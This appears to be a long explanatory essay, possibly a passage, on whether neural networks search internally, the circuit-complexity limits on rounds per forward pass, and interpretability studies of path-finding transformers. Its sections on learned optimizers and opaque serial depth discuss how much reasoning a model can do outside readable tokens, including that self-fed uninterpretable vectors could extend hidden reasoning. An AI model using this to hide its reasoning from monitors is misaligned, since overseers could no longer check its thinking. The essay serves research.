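Producing probabilities doesn't require search, but the reply is too strong if it implies that a network can only search over complete outputs. A chess network could work out where each of White's moves leads, evaluate the resulting positions and turn the values into probabilities. It would output only one set of probabilities, but it would have compared moves to produce them.

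A better way to separate these cases is to ask whether the network represents a criterion that it applies to the candidates. If it does, an experimenter might be able to change the criterion without changing the candidates. For instance, changing the customer service model's criterion to favor long conversations would change its ranking of the 1,000 replies. The last step of a language model has no such criterion; it only converts the final state into scores, using a fixed set of weights for each word.

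This answer counts one-shot evaluation as search and excludes ordinary word prediction, but it depends on what it means to represent an objective "explicitly", which is hardly clearer than "search". A network's criterion could be spread across many weights, or differ slightly from one candidate to the next, and the definition leaves unclear when it would no longer count as explicit.

### Why later candidates might have to depend on earlier results

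A process that scores a fixed list can choose only what is on the list. If the list contains White's possible first moves, the process can choose knight to g6, but not the whole plan that ends in checkmate. To consider that plan, it would need a list of three-move sequences.

A longer list is practical for three moves but not for ten. Hill climbing can build a ten-move sequence with 300 evaluations, 30 at each step. It may well miss the best sequence, and in chess it would have to choose Black's moves from Black's point of view. But it can reach sequences that no manageable list would include.

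People who worry about learned optimizers have a serious reason to care whether later steps depend on earlier results. A process that builds on its own results can arrive at long plans that nobody listed, while a process limited to 30 ready-made options is easier to check.

Still, a list that is fixed before scoring can be new to the network. The legal moves depend on the board, so a network that scores each of them once can deal with a position it has never seen. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to generalize well because it can work out the best action for each case. One-shot evaluation can do that too, but it can't cover a space that is too large to list.

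Iterative methods may also recover from errors. To find the square root of 2, one can start with a guess x and repeatedly replace it with the average of x and 2/x. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, then 1.417, then 1.414. If someone changes the 1.5 to 3, the next values are 1.833, 1.462, 1.415 and 1.414, so the method reaches the same answer after a few extra steps. One-shot evaluation has no later steps to correct a wrong score, so a large enough error makes it pick the wrong candidate.

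A system that keeps heading for its target despite interference is harder to stop, so this difference matters in its own right. But it doesn't justify defining search as iterative, because many iterative searches don't recover from interference either. For example, hill climbing may never return to the right candidate after dropping it because of a bad score.

### The trouble with breadth-first search

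The strictest definition of search requires that a process's scores determine which candidates it considers next. Breadth-first search doesn't meet this definition because it expands candidates in a fixed order, yet it is one of the first search algorithms in most AI textbooks. Depth-first search, which follows each path to its end before trying the next, doesn't meet it either.

Oddly, the rule would also mean that a neural network that worked through the whole three-move game tree in a fixed order was not searching, even if that was how it found the knight sacrifice.

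A defender could relax the rule and require only that new candidates come from earlier ones, whatever their scores. Breadth-first search would then count and one-shot evaluation wouldn't, but the answer could depend on trivial details. Take a program that looks for a divisor of 91 by trying 2, 3, 4 and so on until it reaches 7. It could produce each number by adding 1 to the one before, or it could read the same numbers from a stored list. Only the first version meets the relaxed rule. Yet both run the same tests in the same order and stop at the same point, so it would be strange to say that only one of them searches.

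A rule based on stopping doesn't separate search from other computation any better. Breadth-first search stops when a candidate passes its test, so its results affect what it considers later. The same is true of the program that reads numbers from a stored list. If that program tested the whole list at once, it would no longer count as search, even though it would find the same divisor.

Textbooks already call the methods that the strict rule describes, such as best-first search, "informed" search, and they call breadth-first search "uninformed" search. *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing* uses the word "search" both for a one-level tree and for a tree whose shape the player may choose as the search proceeds, going deeper only where this seems likely to help. Someone who cares about guidance can say "guided search" without having to explain why breadth-first search isn't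 search.

### Describing the kind of search

Instead of giving a yes-or-no answer, we could describe each process by how many candidates it considers, how many rounds it uses and what its later candidates depend on. *Searching for Search (old)* partly does this by listing questions about a search process: whether the way it chooses new candidates can change in response to what it discovers, whether that depends on how much time has passed, and what the process remembers. The notes also link breadth to parallel computation and depth to serial computation, and say that search can involve both.

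Hubinger also sometimes talks about search as a matter of degree. On AXRP, Hubinger discussed OpenAI Five, a group of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level, and guessed that they relied on many heuristics and did "not very much" search, if any.

For chess, the descriptions might look like this:

| Process | Candidates | Rounds | What new candidates depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
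| Scoring each legal move once | About 30 | 1 | Nothing earlier |
| Looking ahead along one line for three moves | One line | 3 | The moves before them |
| Breadth-first search through three moves | Up to about 27,900 | 3 | Earlier candidates |
| Leela's full engine with 400 simulated lines | Up to 400 lines | Up to 400 | Earlier candidates and their scores |

This would remove the disagreement over one-move look-ahead, since everyone could accept the description "about 30 candidates in one round". It would also make claims about networks easier to test. The claim that a network searches may be true on one definition and false on another, but an experimenter can use probes and patches to check whether the network extends at least two first moves and drops one of them if its score falls.

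But the graded approach still needs a threshold, because before counting rounds we have to know that a process has candidates and evaluates them. Otherwise, a network that gradually improves a single answer over 15 layers would seem to have 15 rounds of search. An image classifier also narrows down the possibilities from layer to layer, but it may never represent two labels as alternatives and compare them. So even without requiring a minimum number of rounds, we still have to ask whether a process has an explicit objective.

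Sometimes more than one description fits the same process. If a network has two plans and later has one plan with features of both, it may have merged them, or it may have changed one and discarded the other. Researchers who describe this differently could also count the rounds differently.

More rounds don't necessarily make a search more powerful. With one question per round, ten rounds are enough for binary search to find one of 1,024 numbers, but they can check only ten of 1,024 unmarked boxes. We learn little from the number of rounds unless we also know how much each result helps us choose the next candidate.

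Someone deciding whether a network is a mesa-optimizer still needs a cut-off, and the right one may depend on why they are asking. A single round is enough to cause trouble if the concern is that the network selects its outputs by the wrong criterion. If they are worried that it could put together long plans nobody anticipated, the 'number of dependent rounds' it can complete before it has to produce an output is the relevant measure.

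## How many rounds of search fit in one forward pass?

A transformer must answer after a fixed number of layers, which limits how many rounds of search it can run. Leela's full engine can examine 400 lines of play one after another, but its network has only 15 layers. Complexity theory, which studies the resources that problems require, shows what a fixed number of layers can't do as problems keep growing. For problems of a given size, we can roughly estimate how many rounds fit by counting layers.

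### Circuits of fixed depth

Theorists model parallel computation with circuits, which are made of gates that compute simple functions such as AND (are all the inputs 1?) and OR (is at least one input 1?). A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on one another can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the circuit would take with unlimited parallel hardware.

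TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve. The depth must stay the same however long the input gets, and the size may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n². Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, these circuits have majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. A gate can take any number of inputs. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes a version of these circuits as a discrete analogue of a neural network. That version uses threshold gates, which add up weighted inputs and output 1 if the total is high enough.

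NC1 is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve in depth proportional to log n, using gates with at most two inputs. An AND of 1,024 inputs takes one gate in a TC0 circuit but ten levels of two-input gates. Two-input gates can also compute a majority in logarithmic depth, so NC1 contains everything in TC0, and most theorists believe it contains more.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a TC0 circuit can compute a transformer's forward pass. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists the assumptions: the number of layers is fixed, the text the network reads has polynomial length, and the numbers inside the network have O(log n) bits of precision, meaning at most a constant times log n. Each layer adds, multiplies and exponentiates these numbers and averages them across positions. Threshold circuits can do all of this in constant depth,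 even when adding n numbers, and a fixed number of layers multiplies that depth by a constant.

For a text of a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20. A few dozen bits are enough to point to any token but far too few to store the whole text. Without a limit on precision, a network could pack any amount of information into one number, and the proof would fail.

One-shot evaluation fits easily within these limits. To choose among 30 moves, a network can score each move with its own copy of the same circuit, then compare all 435 pairs of scores at once. An AND gate for each move checks whether that move won all 29 of its comparisons, with ties going to the move listed first. Choosing among 1,000 candidates would take 499,500 comparisons, but the circuit would be no deeper.

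This works only if the scoring itself is in TC0. If a move's score had to be its true value under perfect play, the scoring circuit would need to do the whole search.

### Why deep game trees are harder

Suppose every game ends in a win or a loss for White. On White's turn, the position is winning for White if at least one move leads to a winning position, which is an OR. On Black's turn, it is winning for White only if every move does, which is an AND. A game tree is therefore a circuit of alternating ORs and ANDs whose inputs are the results at the ends of the branches.

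A TC0 circuit can copy a six-level tree, using one gate for each position. But if trees can be arbitrarily deep, no fixed-depth circuit can copy them all. *TC0 wires*, a page about an open problem in circuit complexity, calls the general task Boolean Formula Evaluation and describes it as NC1-complete. This means the task is in NC1 and a very simple translation can turn any other NC1 problem into it.

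The translation starts with an NC1 circuit of depth c·log₂ n. Copying each gate once for every gate it feeds turns the circuit into a tree. Every gate has at most two inputs, so the tree has at most 2^(c·log₂ n) = n^c leaves, which is polynomial in n. We then move all the NOT gates down to the inputs, using the rule that "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)". Only ANDs and ORs remain above the inputs, so the result is a win-or-lose game tree. If transformers with some fixed number of layers could evaluate every such tree, they could solve every problem in NC1, and TC0 would equal NC1.

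A circuit can save a level by listing complete plans, but this makes it much larger. Suppose White has 30 possible first moves and wants to know whether any of them allows a winning follow-up to each of Black's 30 replies. Normally, this takes an OR over first moves, an AND over replies and another OR over follow-ups. With a list of plans, two levels are enough, because an AND can check each plan against every reply and an OR can check whether any plan passes. But each plan must include a follow-up for every reply, so if White always has 30 follow-ups to choose from, there are 30 × 30³⁰ plans, or about 6 × 10⁴⁵.

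The problem gets even harder if several lines of play can reach the same position and the input describes each position only once. A small diagram can then represent an enormous tree. Evaluating the diagram is P-complete, meaning it's as hard as any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point to a related task, planning when the results of actions are partly random. Under widely believed conjectures, circuits of logarithmic depth can't solve this task in general.

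Some limits don't depend on conjectures. If a network stores each number in a fixed number of bits, however long the text is, He and colleagues place a forward pass in AC0, which is like TC0 without majority gates. Theorists proved in the 1980s that AC0 is smaller than NC1, and *A Circuit Complexity Trichotomy For Regular Languages* (2026) notes that even some very simple pattern-matching problems are in NC1 but not AC0. So under this assumption, no fixed number of layers can evaluate all game trees. Real networks do use a fixed number of bits, but 32 bits is more than log₂ n for any text they read today, so the more generous assumption may describe them just as well.

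Hatami, Hoza and colleagues (2022) proved that one extra level can matter. For small depths d, they found game trees with d + 1 levels that a circuit can compute with a number of wires proportional to n, but that no threshold circuit of depth d can compute with n^(1+γ) wires, where γ is positive but shrinks exponentially as d grows. This doesn't restrict transformers much, because attention already uses about n² operations to compare every token with every other.

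### Has anyone proved that TC0 and NC1 differ?

*TC0 wires* still listed the question as open on August 10, 2026, and the known bounds are far from settling it. A threshold circuit of depth d needs about n^(1 + 2.41^−d) wires to compute parity, which means checking whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. The exponent is about 1.07 at depth 3 and about 1.0002 at depth 10, but separating TC0 from NC1 requires showing that no polynomial number of wires is enough. A small improvement in the bounds would be enough to show this, because proving the same formula for an NC1-complete problem, with every constant above 1 in place of 2.41, would imply that TC0 ≠ NC1.

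Whether TC0 equals NC1 apparently remains open, although AI systems have settled many old problems since August. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, highlighted three results from the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October, and none of the three separates the two classes. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, also from October, describes it as a current frontier to prove that some explicit function needs depth-two threshold circuits of more than polynomial size. This is a much weaker goal, which a proof that TC0 ≠ NC1 would have achieved. In November, *A Circuit Complexity Trichotomy For Regular Languages* discussed what kind of problem could separate the classes but did not mention that anyone had separated them.

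The lower bounds that AI systems proved in November don't separate TC0 from NC1. Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which is about computing polynomials with additions and multiplications. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it doesn't imply the corresponding result for Boolean circuits. Faisal reported in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (2026) that an OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication also contained the first bound of its kind above linear size for Boolean circuits. That bound is for checking whether all the items in a list are different. A constant-depth circuit can do this by comparing every pair, so this task can't separate the two classes either.

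TC0 ≠ NC1 therefore seems to be unproved as of early December 2026, but this could change quickly. On November 25, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that a proof of P ≠ NP now felt close. A week later, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow told readers not to expect AI to settle that question soon. Proving P ≠ NP wouldn't by itself separate TC0 from NC1, though a technique powerful enough to prove it might help.

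The conjecture could also be false. Many results about the difficulty of problems relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis until OpenAI refuted it in October, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). If TC0 equals NC1, circuits of some fixed depth could evaluate every game tree, though they might need to be impractically large.

### Counting rounds in a real network

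These theorems don't determine how much search a 15-layer network can do on a chess position, because they concern inputs that grow without limit. Ordinary chess has a finite number of positions, so an impractically large lookup table could play it perfectly in constant depth.

For a real network, a simple estimate is more useful. If one round takes c layers, a network with L layers has room for about L/c rounds:

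| Layers per round | Leela's network (15 layers) | GPT-3 (96 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 rounds | 32 rounds |
| 5 | 3 rounds | 19 rounds |
| 8 | 1 round | 12 rounds |

The true numbers are probably lower, since a network also needs some layers to interpret its input and prepare its output.

The number of layers per round depends on the kind of search. Suppose a chess network needs one layer to generate the next moves, three to score the resulting positions and one to compare the scores. Guided expansion has to do all of this before choosing what to expand next, so each round takes five layers, and three rounds fit in 15 layers.

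Unguided expansion doesn't need scores to choose which positions to expand, so it can generate one level of the tree per layer, score all the final positions together, and then pass the results back up with one maximum or minimum per layer. Looking r moves ahead takes r layers to expand the tree, 3 to score the positions, and r to pass the results back, so the same network could look six moves ahead.

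But it would run out of space long before that. Leela's network holds 49,152 numbers after each layer (768 for each square), while there are about 27,000 sequences of three moves, 810,000 of four and 729 million of six. Even at one number per sequence, only the sequences of three moves would fit. To go deeper, the network would have to drop most of the tree or compactly represent what many sequences have in common.

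Guided expansion uses much less space because it keeps only promising candidates, but each round takes more layers. So it works better in a network with many layers and few numbers per layer, while scoring a large set of candidates at once works better in a wide, shallow one.

### Covering 32 steps in five rounds

A network can sometimes look more steps ahead than it has rounds. Suppose the input lists 1,000 places, each with an arrow to another place, and the task is to find where 32 arrows lead from a given start. Following them one at a time takes 32 rounds, but the network can instead process all the places in parallel. In the first round, it looks up the arrow at the place each arrow points to, which gives every place's destination after two steps. In the second round, it looks up the two-step result at each of those destinations, which gives the destination after four steps. The distance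 doubles each round, so 32 steps take five rounds.

| Round | Each place knows where it leads after |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 steps |
| 2 | 4 steps |
| 3 | 8 steps |
| 4 | 16 steps |
| 5 | 32 steps |

Ten rounds would cover 1,024 steps. Attention is well suited to this, because a token can look up the token it points to and copy what is stored there. But all 1,000 places have to do a lookup in every round, so covering 32 steps in five rounds takes 5,000 lookups instead of 32.

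Doubling also works when each place has several arrows and the task is to find the shortest route. The network then keeps a table of the shortest known distance between every two places. In each round, it considers every possible midpoint z and updates the distance from x to y:

d(x, y) = the minimum over z of d(x, z) + d(z, y).

If x itself counts as a possible midpoint, at distance zero from x, the table keeps the short routes as well. After five rounds, it contains the length of the shortest route of up to 32 steps between any two places. With 1,000 places, each round takes a billion sums, but the method always finds the right answer.

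Two proofs show that transformers can use this kind of shortcut. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that transformers whose depth grows in proportion to log n can decide whether a path connects two points in a graph. Transformers of fixed depth can't do this if standard conjectures hold. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) shows that transformers can follow a chain of k lookups with a number of layers proportional to log k. In both cases, doubling the length of the problem requires only a constant number of extra layers. The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. However, researchers have found a similar merging of paths in some trained transformers.

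Doubling is much less useful in chess. In the example with arrows, the input lists every place, so the network can compute two-step results for all of them before determining which ones it needs. A chess position doesn't list the positions that might arise 16 moves later. The network would have to generate them first, and there are far too many.

Doubling also makes experiments harder to interpret. If a probe can read the 32nd step of a path from a network's activations, the network may have used only five rounds to find it. Each round depends on the one before, but the expansion is unguided because no score affects which paths the network considers next.

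### Opaque serial depth

Layers are an imprecise unit, since a layer may contain more dependent steps in one design than in another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead measure the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as the network. Each gate in this circuit performs one elementary operation, such as adding two numbers, taking the larger of two numbers or applying an exponential. The circuit's size must be polynomial in the number of weights, because otherwise a giant lookup table would make almost any function look shallow.

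Opaque serial depth counts only the serial steps between points that people can read. In an ordinary language model, these points are the tokens, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass. Written reasoning can add many more steps, but it doesn't increase this depth because it passes through readable tokens.

Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound from the operations in the network as built. A neuron with four inputs multiplies each of them by a weight (one step), adds the products in pairs (two steps) and applies a simple function to the sum (one step), for a depth of four. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. For Google's Gemma 3 language models, the bounds at the maximum text length are:

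| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Increase when the text doubles in length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 16 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 20 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. Most of the extra weights let it do more in parallel.

The depth bound of 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B counts elementary steps, not rounds of search. The model has 62 layers, so the bound comes to about 188 steps per layer, and most of these are parts of ordinary sums. If a round of search takes five layers, the model can fit about 12 rounds in one forward pass. The model may also use much less depth than the bound allows, and a shallower circuit might compute the same function.

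The measure is more informative for comparing designs. For a transformer with L layers, T tokens and D numbers per token, the bound grows in proportion to L(log T + log D). For a recurrent network it grows in proportion to (L + T) log D, so doubling the length of the text can almost double the number of hidden steps allowed. The result also depends on what counts as readable. If a model fed itself vectors that nobody could interpret instead of words, the hidden chain could continue from one pass to the next.

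### What happens when problems outgrow the network

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that some problems need long chains of dependent steps, and that adding parallel computation can't replace them. The experiments in *Ceiling of a Task* come close to testing this directly. The paper defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that circuits of a given constant depth and polynomial size can reach on it. It proves that a transformer can't exceed this ceiling if its written reasoning is removed, or replaced with text that doesn't depend on what the reasoning said. This holds however the model was trained, and even if it is run a fixed number of extra times.

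One of their tasks resembles a shell game with five cups. The network gets a list of rearrangements and has to work out their combined effect. The task uses only half of the 120 ways to order five cups, so there are 60 possible answers. As the list grows, the highest accuracy the network can reach falls to about 1.7%, the level of random guessing. This result again depends on the assumption that TC0 ≠ NC1, because the task is NC1-complete.

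He and colleagues trained small transformers, most of them with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements. The models that wrote down the running result after each rearrangement solved lists of every length. Those that had to answer at once did well on short lists but worse on longer ones. The number of rearrangements a network could track levelled off at a limit, which was higher for networks with more layers.

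This is good evidence that depth limits trained networks in practice, not just in theory. But the task involves no search, since the network never has to compare candidates. It measures how many dependent steps fit in a pass, and a round of search may take several steps. A network that can handle long lists may also have learned a shortcut, such as combining neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, which would take seven rounds for a list of 128.

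He and colleagues also erased the reasoning of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. How well a model could do on these problems in one pass is unknown, so the models may have failed partly because they had learned to rely on written reasoning, not because one pass could never be enough.

Backtracking may need more depth than other kinds of search. In breadth-first search, the candidates at one level don't depend on one another, so a wide network can evaluate them in parallel. A backtracking search has to remember where it left branches untried and return to the most recent of those places first. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, compare this to matching nested brackets, where each closing bracket belongs to the last one still open.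 They derive a minimum error rate for search trees deeper than some multiple of the number of layers. Adding enough layers removes this minimum, but adding width doesn't.

However, Zhang and colleagues assume that the number of layers limits how deep a tree one pass can resolve. They base this on an earlier result that attention can't handle nested structure unless the number of layers or attention heads grows with the input. The TC0 theorem doesn't imply such a limit for brackets. A threshold circuit can count how many brackets are open at each position and compare each closing bracket with the last opening bracket at the same level, in constant depth. The bound depends on the assumption about layers, so it isn't independent evidence for it.

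Their experiments are also hard to interpret. They trained 54 transformers on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. On problems with a lot of backtracking, all 54 stayed below the predicted ceiling, but Zhang and colleagues had fitted that ceiling to the same models. Doubling the width changed the best accuracy by less than one point.

Among medium and large models that labelled each token with its absolute position in the text, deep models beat wide ones in all 18 comparisons, by up to 11.25 points. Among models that used relative positions, the gap was less than one point, so much of depth's advantage seems to depend on how the networks represented positions. The models also wrote out their searches token by token, which spreads the work over many forward passes.

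In another test, Zhang and colleagues gave eight language models tasks with tool calls nested eight levels deep. Accuracy rose from 1–15% to 43–99% when the models handled one level per call. We would expect this if the depth of a single pass were limited, but splitting the task also gave the models a simpler problem each time.

### Learning the same step several times

The estimate of L/c rounds assumes that a network can carry out a round equally well at any depth. But a transformer's layers have separate weights, so for Leela's 15 layers to carry out five rounds of three layers each, training would have to produce five versions of the same routine.

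The later versions may get much less useful feedback during training. If a second round improves the answer in one position out of 20, and a third round in one out of 400, the first version gets useful feedback from almost every position, while the third gets it from only 0.25% of them. Training might improve the network more by using the later layers to refine the first evaluation, which helps almost everywhere. A network with room for five rounds could therefore end up running only one or two.

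A network with separate layers can also store knowledge in a layer that runs before that knowledge is needed. To name the birthplace of a novel's author, a language model has to identify the author first and then recall where that person was born. If only its early layers can recall the birthplace, the model may identify the author too late to use that knowledge. Similarly, a chess network may recognise a checkmate on the current board but miss the same checkmate in a position that it first represents at layer 12.

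The residual stream makes it easier for a network to learn versions of the same routine in different layers, because a later version can use information in the format an earlier one produced, and the versions don't have to be identical. But a network that reuses its layers doesn't need to learn the routine more than once, so anything that improves it in one round improves it in all of them.

### Does a fixed depth leave room only for heuristics?

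If TC0 ≠ NC1 and game trees can grow without limit, then for any fixed number of layers, some trees will be too deep for a network to evaluate exactly in a single pass. For those trees, the network can only approximate the results of search with heuristics, meaning rules of thumb that usually work.

A fixed number of layers doesn't rule out exact search on problems of limited size. Five rounds of doubling the route length can find the shortest route of up to 32 steps, and six levels of ANDs and ORs can evaluate a six-level game tree. These examples don't show whether training produces such procedures.

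A process can also use heuristics and still count as search. Nobody doubts that Leela's full engine searches, even though it relies on a network's estimates and almost never proves that its move is best.

The claim is more convincing as a prediction about strong chess networks. If Leela's network ran three guided rounds of 20 positions each, it would cover 60 positions, compared with 400 simulated lines for the full engine in the DeepMind tests. Three rounds could find a short sacrifice and checkmate, but in most positions the network's strength would have to come mainly from how well it evaluates each candidate. A network might also search small trees exactly and use heuristics for larger ones, so failing on deep problems wouldn't show that it never searches.

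## What do transformers trained to find paths actually compute?

Researchers can find out which procedures training produces by training small transformers on path-finding puzzles, where the right answer is easy to compute, and then examining the networks' internals. Two studies worked out most of what such networks had learned.

### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a transformer to find paths in trees with 16 nodes, in which each node has at most two children. The input lists the edges of the tree, each as a parent followed by a child. Then come the goal, which is always a leaf (a node without children), and the root. The network has to output the path from the root to the goal, one node per forward pass. For a smaller tree, the input might be

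3 7, 3 5, 7 2, 7 9 | 9 : 3

and the correct output would be 7, then 9.

The network has six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million weights. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. The paper's formula gives about 2 × 10²⁰ possible trees of this kind, so memorisation can't explain the result.

The first step is the hard one. At node 3, the network has to choose between 7 and 5, and the right choice depends on what lies further down. A path down from the root may branch at every node. But each node has only one parent, so the path up from the goal involves no choices at all. The network takes advantage of this:

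1. Layer 1 copies each parent to the position of its child, so that one position holds the whole edge. It also copies the goal to the final position, where the network makes its prediction.
2. In layer 2, attention at the final position finds the edge whose child is the goal and copies the parent. In the example, the final position now holds 9 and 7.
3. Each later layer repeats this with the parent it has just found, and so climbs one more level.

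Brinkmann and colleagues call this backward chaining. Layers 2 to 6 can each climb one edge, so the network can climb up to five edges in a single pass. If it reaches the current node sooner, the remaining heads stop climbing.

The best evidence comes from a strict form of activation patching. If the explanation is right, the head in layer 4 writes only the node three edges above the goal, so its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that share this node. Brinkmann and colleagues swapped each head's output in this way, and the network kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five edges. They analysed only inputs that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although the network was trained on edges in shuffled order.

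This also shows that training can produce the same lookup in several consecutive layers, even when each layer has its own weights. A round takes only one layer here because the network just looks up an edge and doesn't have to compute a score.

### When the path is longer than the layers allow

The network also computes partial paths at other positions in the input at the same time. It uses these "register tokens" as working memory. Some are commas, which carry no information needed for the task, and others hold only information that has already been copied elsewhere. At each register token, the network starts from some node and traces a path up the tree. The final position might then hold the partial path B → C → G, where G is the goal, while a register token holds A → E → B. Because both contain B, the last layers can join them into A → E → B → C → G.

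A probe recovered the expected partial paths from the register tokens after layer 4 with a score of 0.93 out of 1. Brinkmann and colleagues also replaced the activations at these tokens with activations from other trees. This made no difference when the goal was up to four edges away and very little at five, but it had a large effect on longer paths.

The register tokens don't pick out promising nodes. The one at position 36, for example, usually starts from node 6, but it starts elsewhere if node 6 is a leaf or hasn't appeared in the input yet. The choice of partial paths also can't depend on the goal, because the register tokens come before the goal in the input and information in this network can only flow from earlier positions to later ones.

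When chaining and merging aren't enough, the network's last two layers use a heuristic that favours children of the current node that have children of their own. Each edge raises the score of its parent and lowers the score of its child, except that edges from the current node don't count. If each effect is worth one point, a child of the current node scores +1 if it has one child and 0 if it is a leaf, while leaves elsewhere in the tree score −1. This heuristic is sensible because the next node can't be a leaf if the goal is several edges away. It is a form of one-shot evaluation, so a six-layer network can use both one-shot evaluation and step-by-step expansion.

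### Merging sets of reachable vertices

In a general graph, several edges may lead to the same node, so working backward from the goal can still involve choices. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on directed graphs without cycles. The input lists the edges, a start and a goal, and the network has to output the next node on a path from the start to the goal. Their main network has six layers with one attention head each and handles graphs of up to 41 nodes. Every position can receive information from every other, unlike in Brinkmann's network.

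In the algorithm that Saparov and colleagues propose, the position of each vertex holds a set of vertices that can be reached from it. In each layer, attention finds a vertex at the edge of this set and copies in the set stored there. The merged set can reach up to twice as far. (The network can also work in the other direction and store the vertices that lead to each vertex.)

Take eight vertices in a line, 1 → 2 → 3 and so on up to 8. Layer 1 reads the edges, and the later layers merge sets:

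| After layer | Set at vertex 1 | Set at vertex 2 | Set at vertex 3 | Set at vertex 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 5–6 |
| 2 | 1–3 | 2–4 | 3–5 | 5–7 |
| 3 | 1–5 | 2–6 | 3–7 | 5–8 |
| 4 | 1–8 | 2–8 | 3–8 | 5–8 |

Vertex 1 merges its set with vertex 2's in layer 2, vertex 3's in layer 3 and vertex 5's in layer 4. Its set contains the whole line after four layers, whereas following one edge per layer would take seven.

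Now suppose that a dead-end path also runs from vertex 1 through vertices 9, 10 and 11. The set at vertex 9 grows in the same way as the others, and after layer 2 it contains all three. The goal doesn't affect how the sets grow, but if the goal is 8, a network can choose vertex 2 over vertex 9 because only the set at vertex 2 contains 8.

### How they identified the algorithm

Saparov and colleagues looked for the important attention operations by setting each attention weight to zero, or raising it to the largest value in its row, and measuring the effect on the output or on later operations. For each important operation, they then changed the vertex numbers and positions in the input one at a time to learn what information it relied on. Finally, they linked these operations into chains from the input to the output.

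An example counted as explained if an unbroken series of merges carried every vertex on the path to the final position. This held for 92–99% of examples in a network trained on suitable graphs, depending on how much lookahead was required, and for at most 5% in an untrained network. Only 69–86% of the merges combined the largest sets available, so the reach often grew by less than a factor of two. Faster growth was largely unnecessary because the network had more layers than its longest paths required.

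### Why the training graphs matter so much

In randomly generated graphs, the goal is usually only one or two steps away, so a network rarely needs to look further. Saparov and colleagues therefore also built "balanced" graphs, which require every distance equally often and contain extra edges that make shortcuts unreliable. They trained each network on 883 million examples and tested how often it chose a correct next vertex:

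| Training graphs | 4 steps ahead | 5 steps | 12 steps | 16 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 93% | 26% | 40% | 50% | 49% |
| Balanced, up to 12 steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 49% |
| Balanced, up to 20 steps | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 97% |

All three networks have the same design, so the first one's failure at five steps wasn't due to a lack of layers.

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) helps explain such failures. Ye, Fu and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to determine which vertices of a 20-vertex graph are connected. The networks were almost perfect on new random graphs but almost always failed on graphs made of two separate ten-vertex chains.

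Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve the task if no two connected vertices are more than 3^L steps apart. Each layer multiplies three copies of its current table of connections, which can triple the distance the table covers. Two layers can therefore cover nine steps, so they should have been enough for both the ten-vertex chain, which is nine steps long, and the eight-vertex line, which is seven.

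But training can also strengthen a shortcut, which is to predict that two vertices are connected if both have many edges. Ye and colleagues showed that training on graphs within the 3^L limit strengthens the algorithm, while training on graphs beyond it strengthens the shortcut. When they left out the graphs beyond the limit, both simplified and standard transformers learned the algorithm. The best training examples therefore seem to be hard enough that shortcuts fail, but not too hard for a network of that depth to solve.

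The training signal can matter as much as the graphs. In one very simple task, several arms branch out from a starting point, and a language model has to write out the arm that contains the goal. With standard training, models do no better than guessing. Frydenlund (2025, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*) traced this failure to a shortcut that leaves too little training signal for learning the task, and got the same kind of model to solve it by changing how it was trained.

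### Larger graphs, larger models and written steps

Saparov and colleagues also trained eight-layer networks on graphs with increasing maximum sizes, using 14 random initializations for each maximum. The share of networks that learned the task fell to almost zero as the maximum approached 50 vertices. The researchers then kept the maximum at 31 vertices and varied the networks from 0.9 million to 60.4 million weights, not counting embeddings. Larger networks improved faster early in training, but they didn't reliably need fewer examples to master the task.

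Saparov and colleagues conclude that increasing scale will probably not produce robust search. But 60 million weights is very few compared with today's language models, and the researchers acknowledge that much larger models might behave differently.

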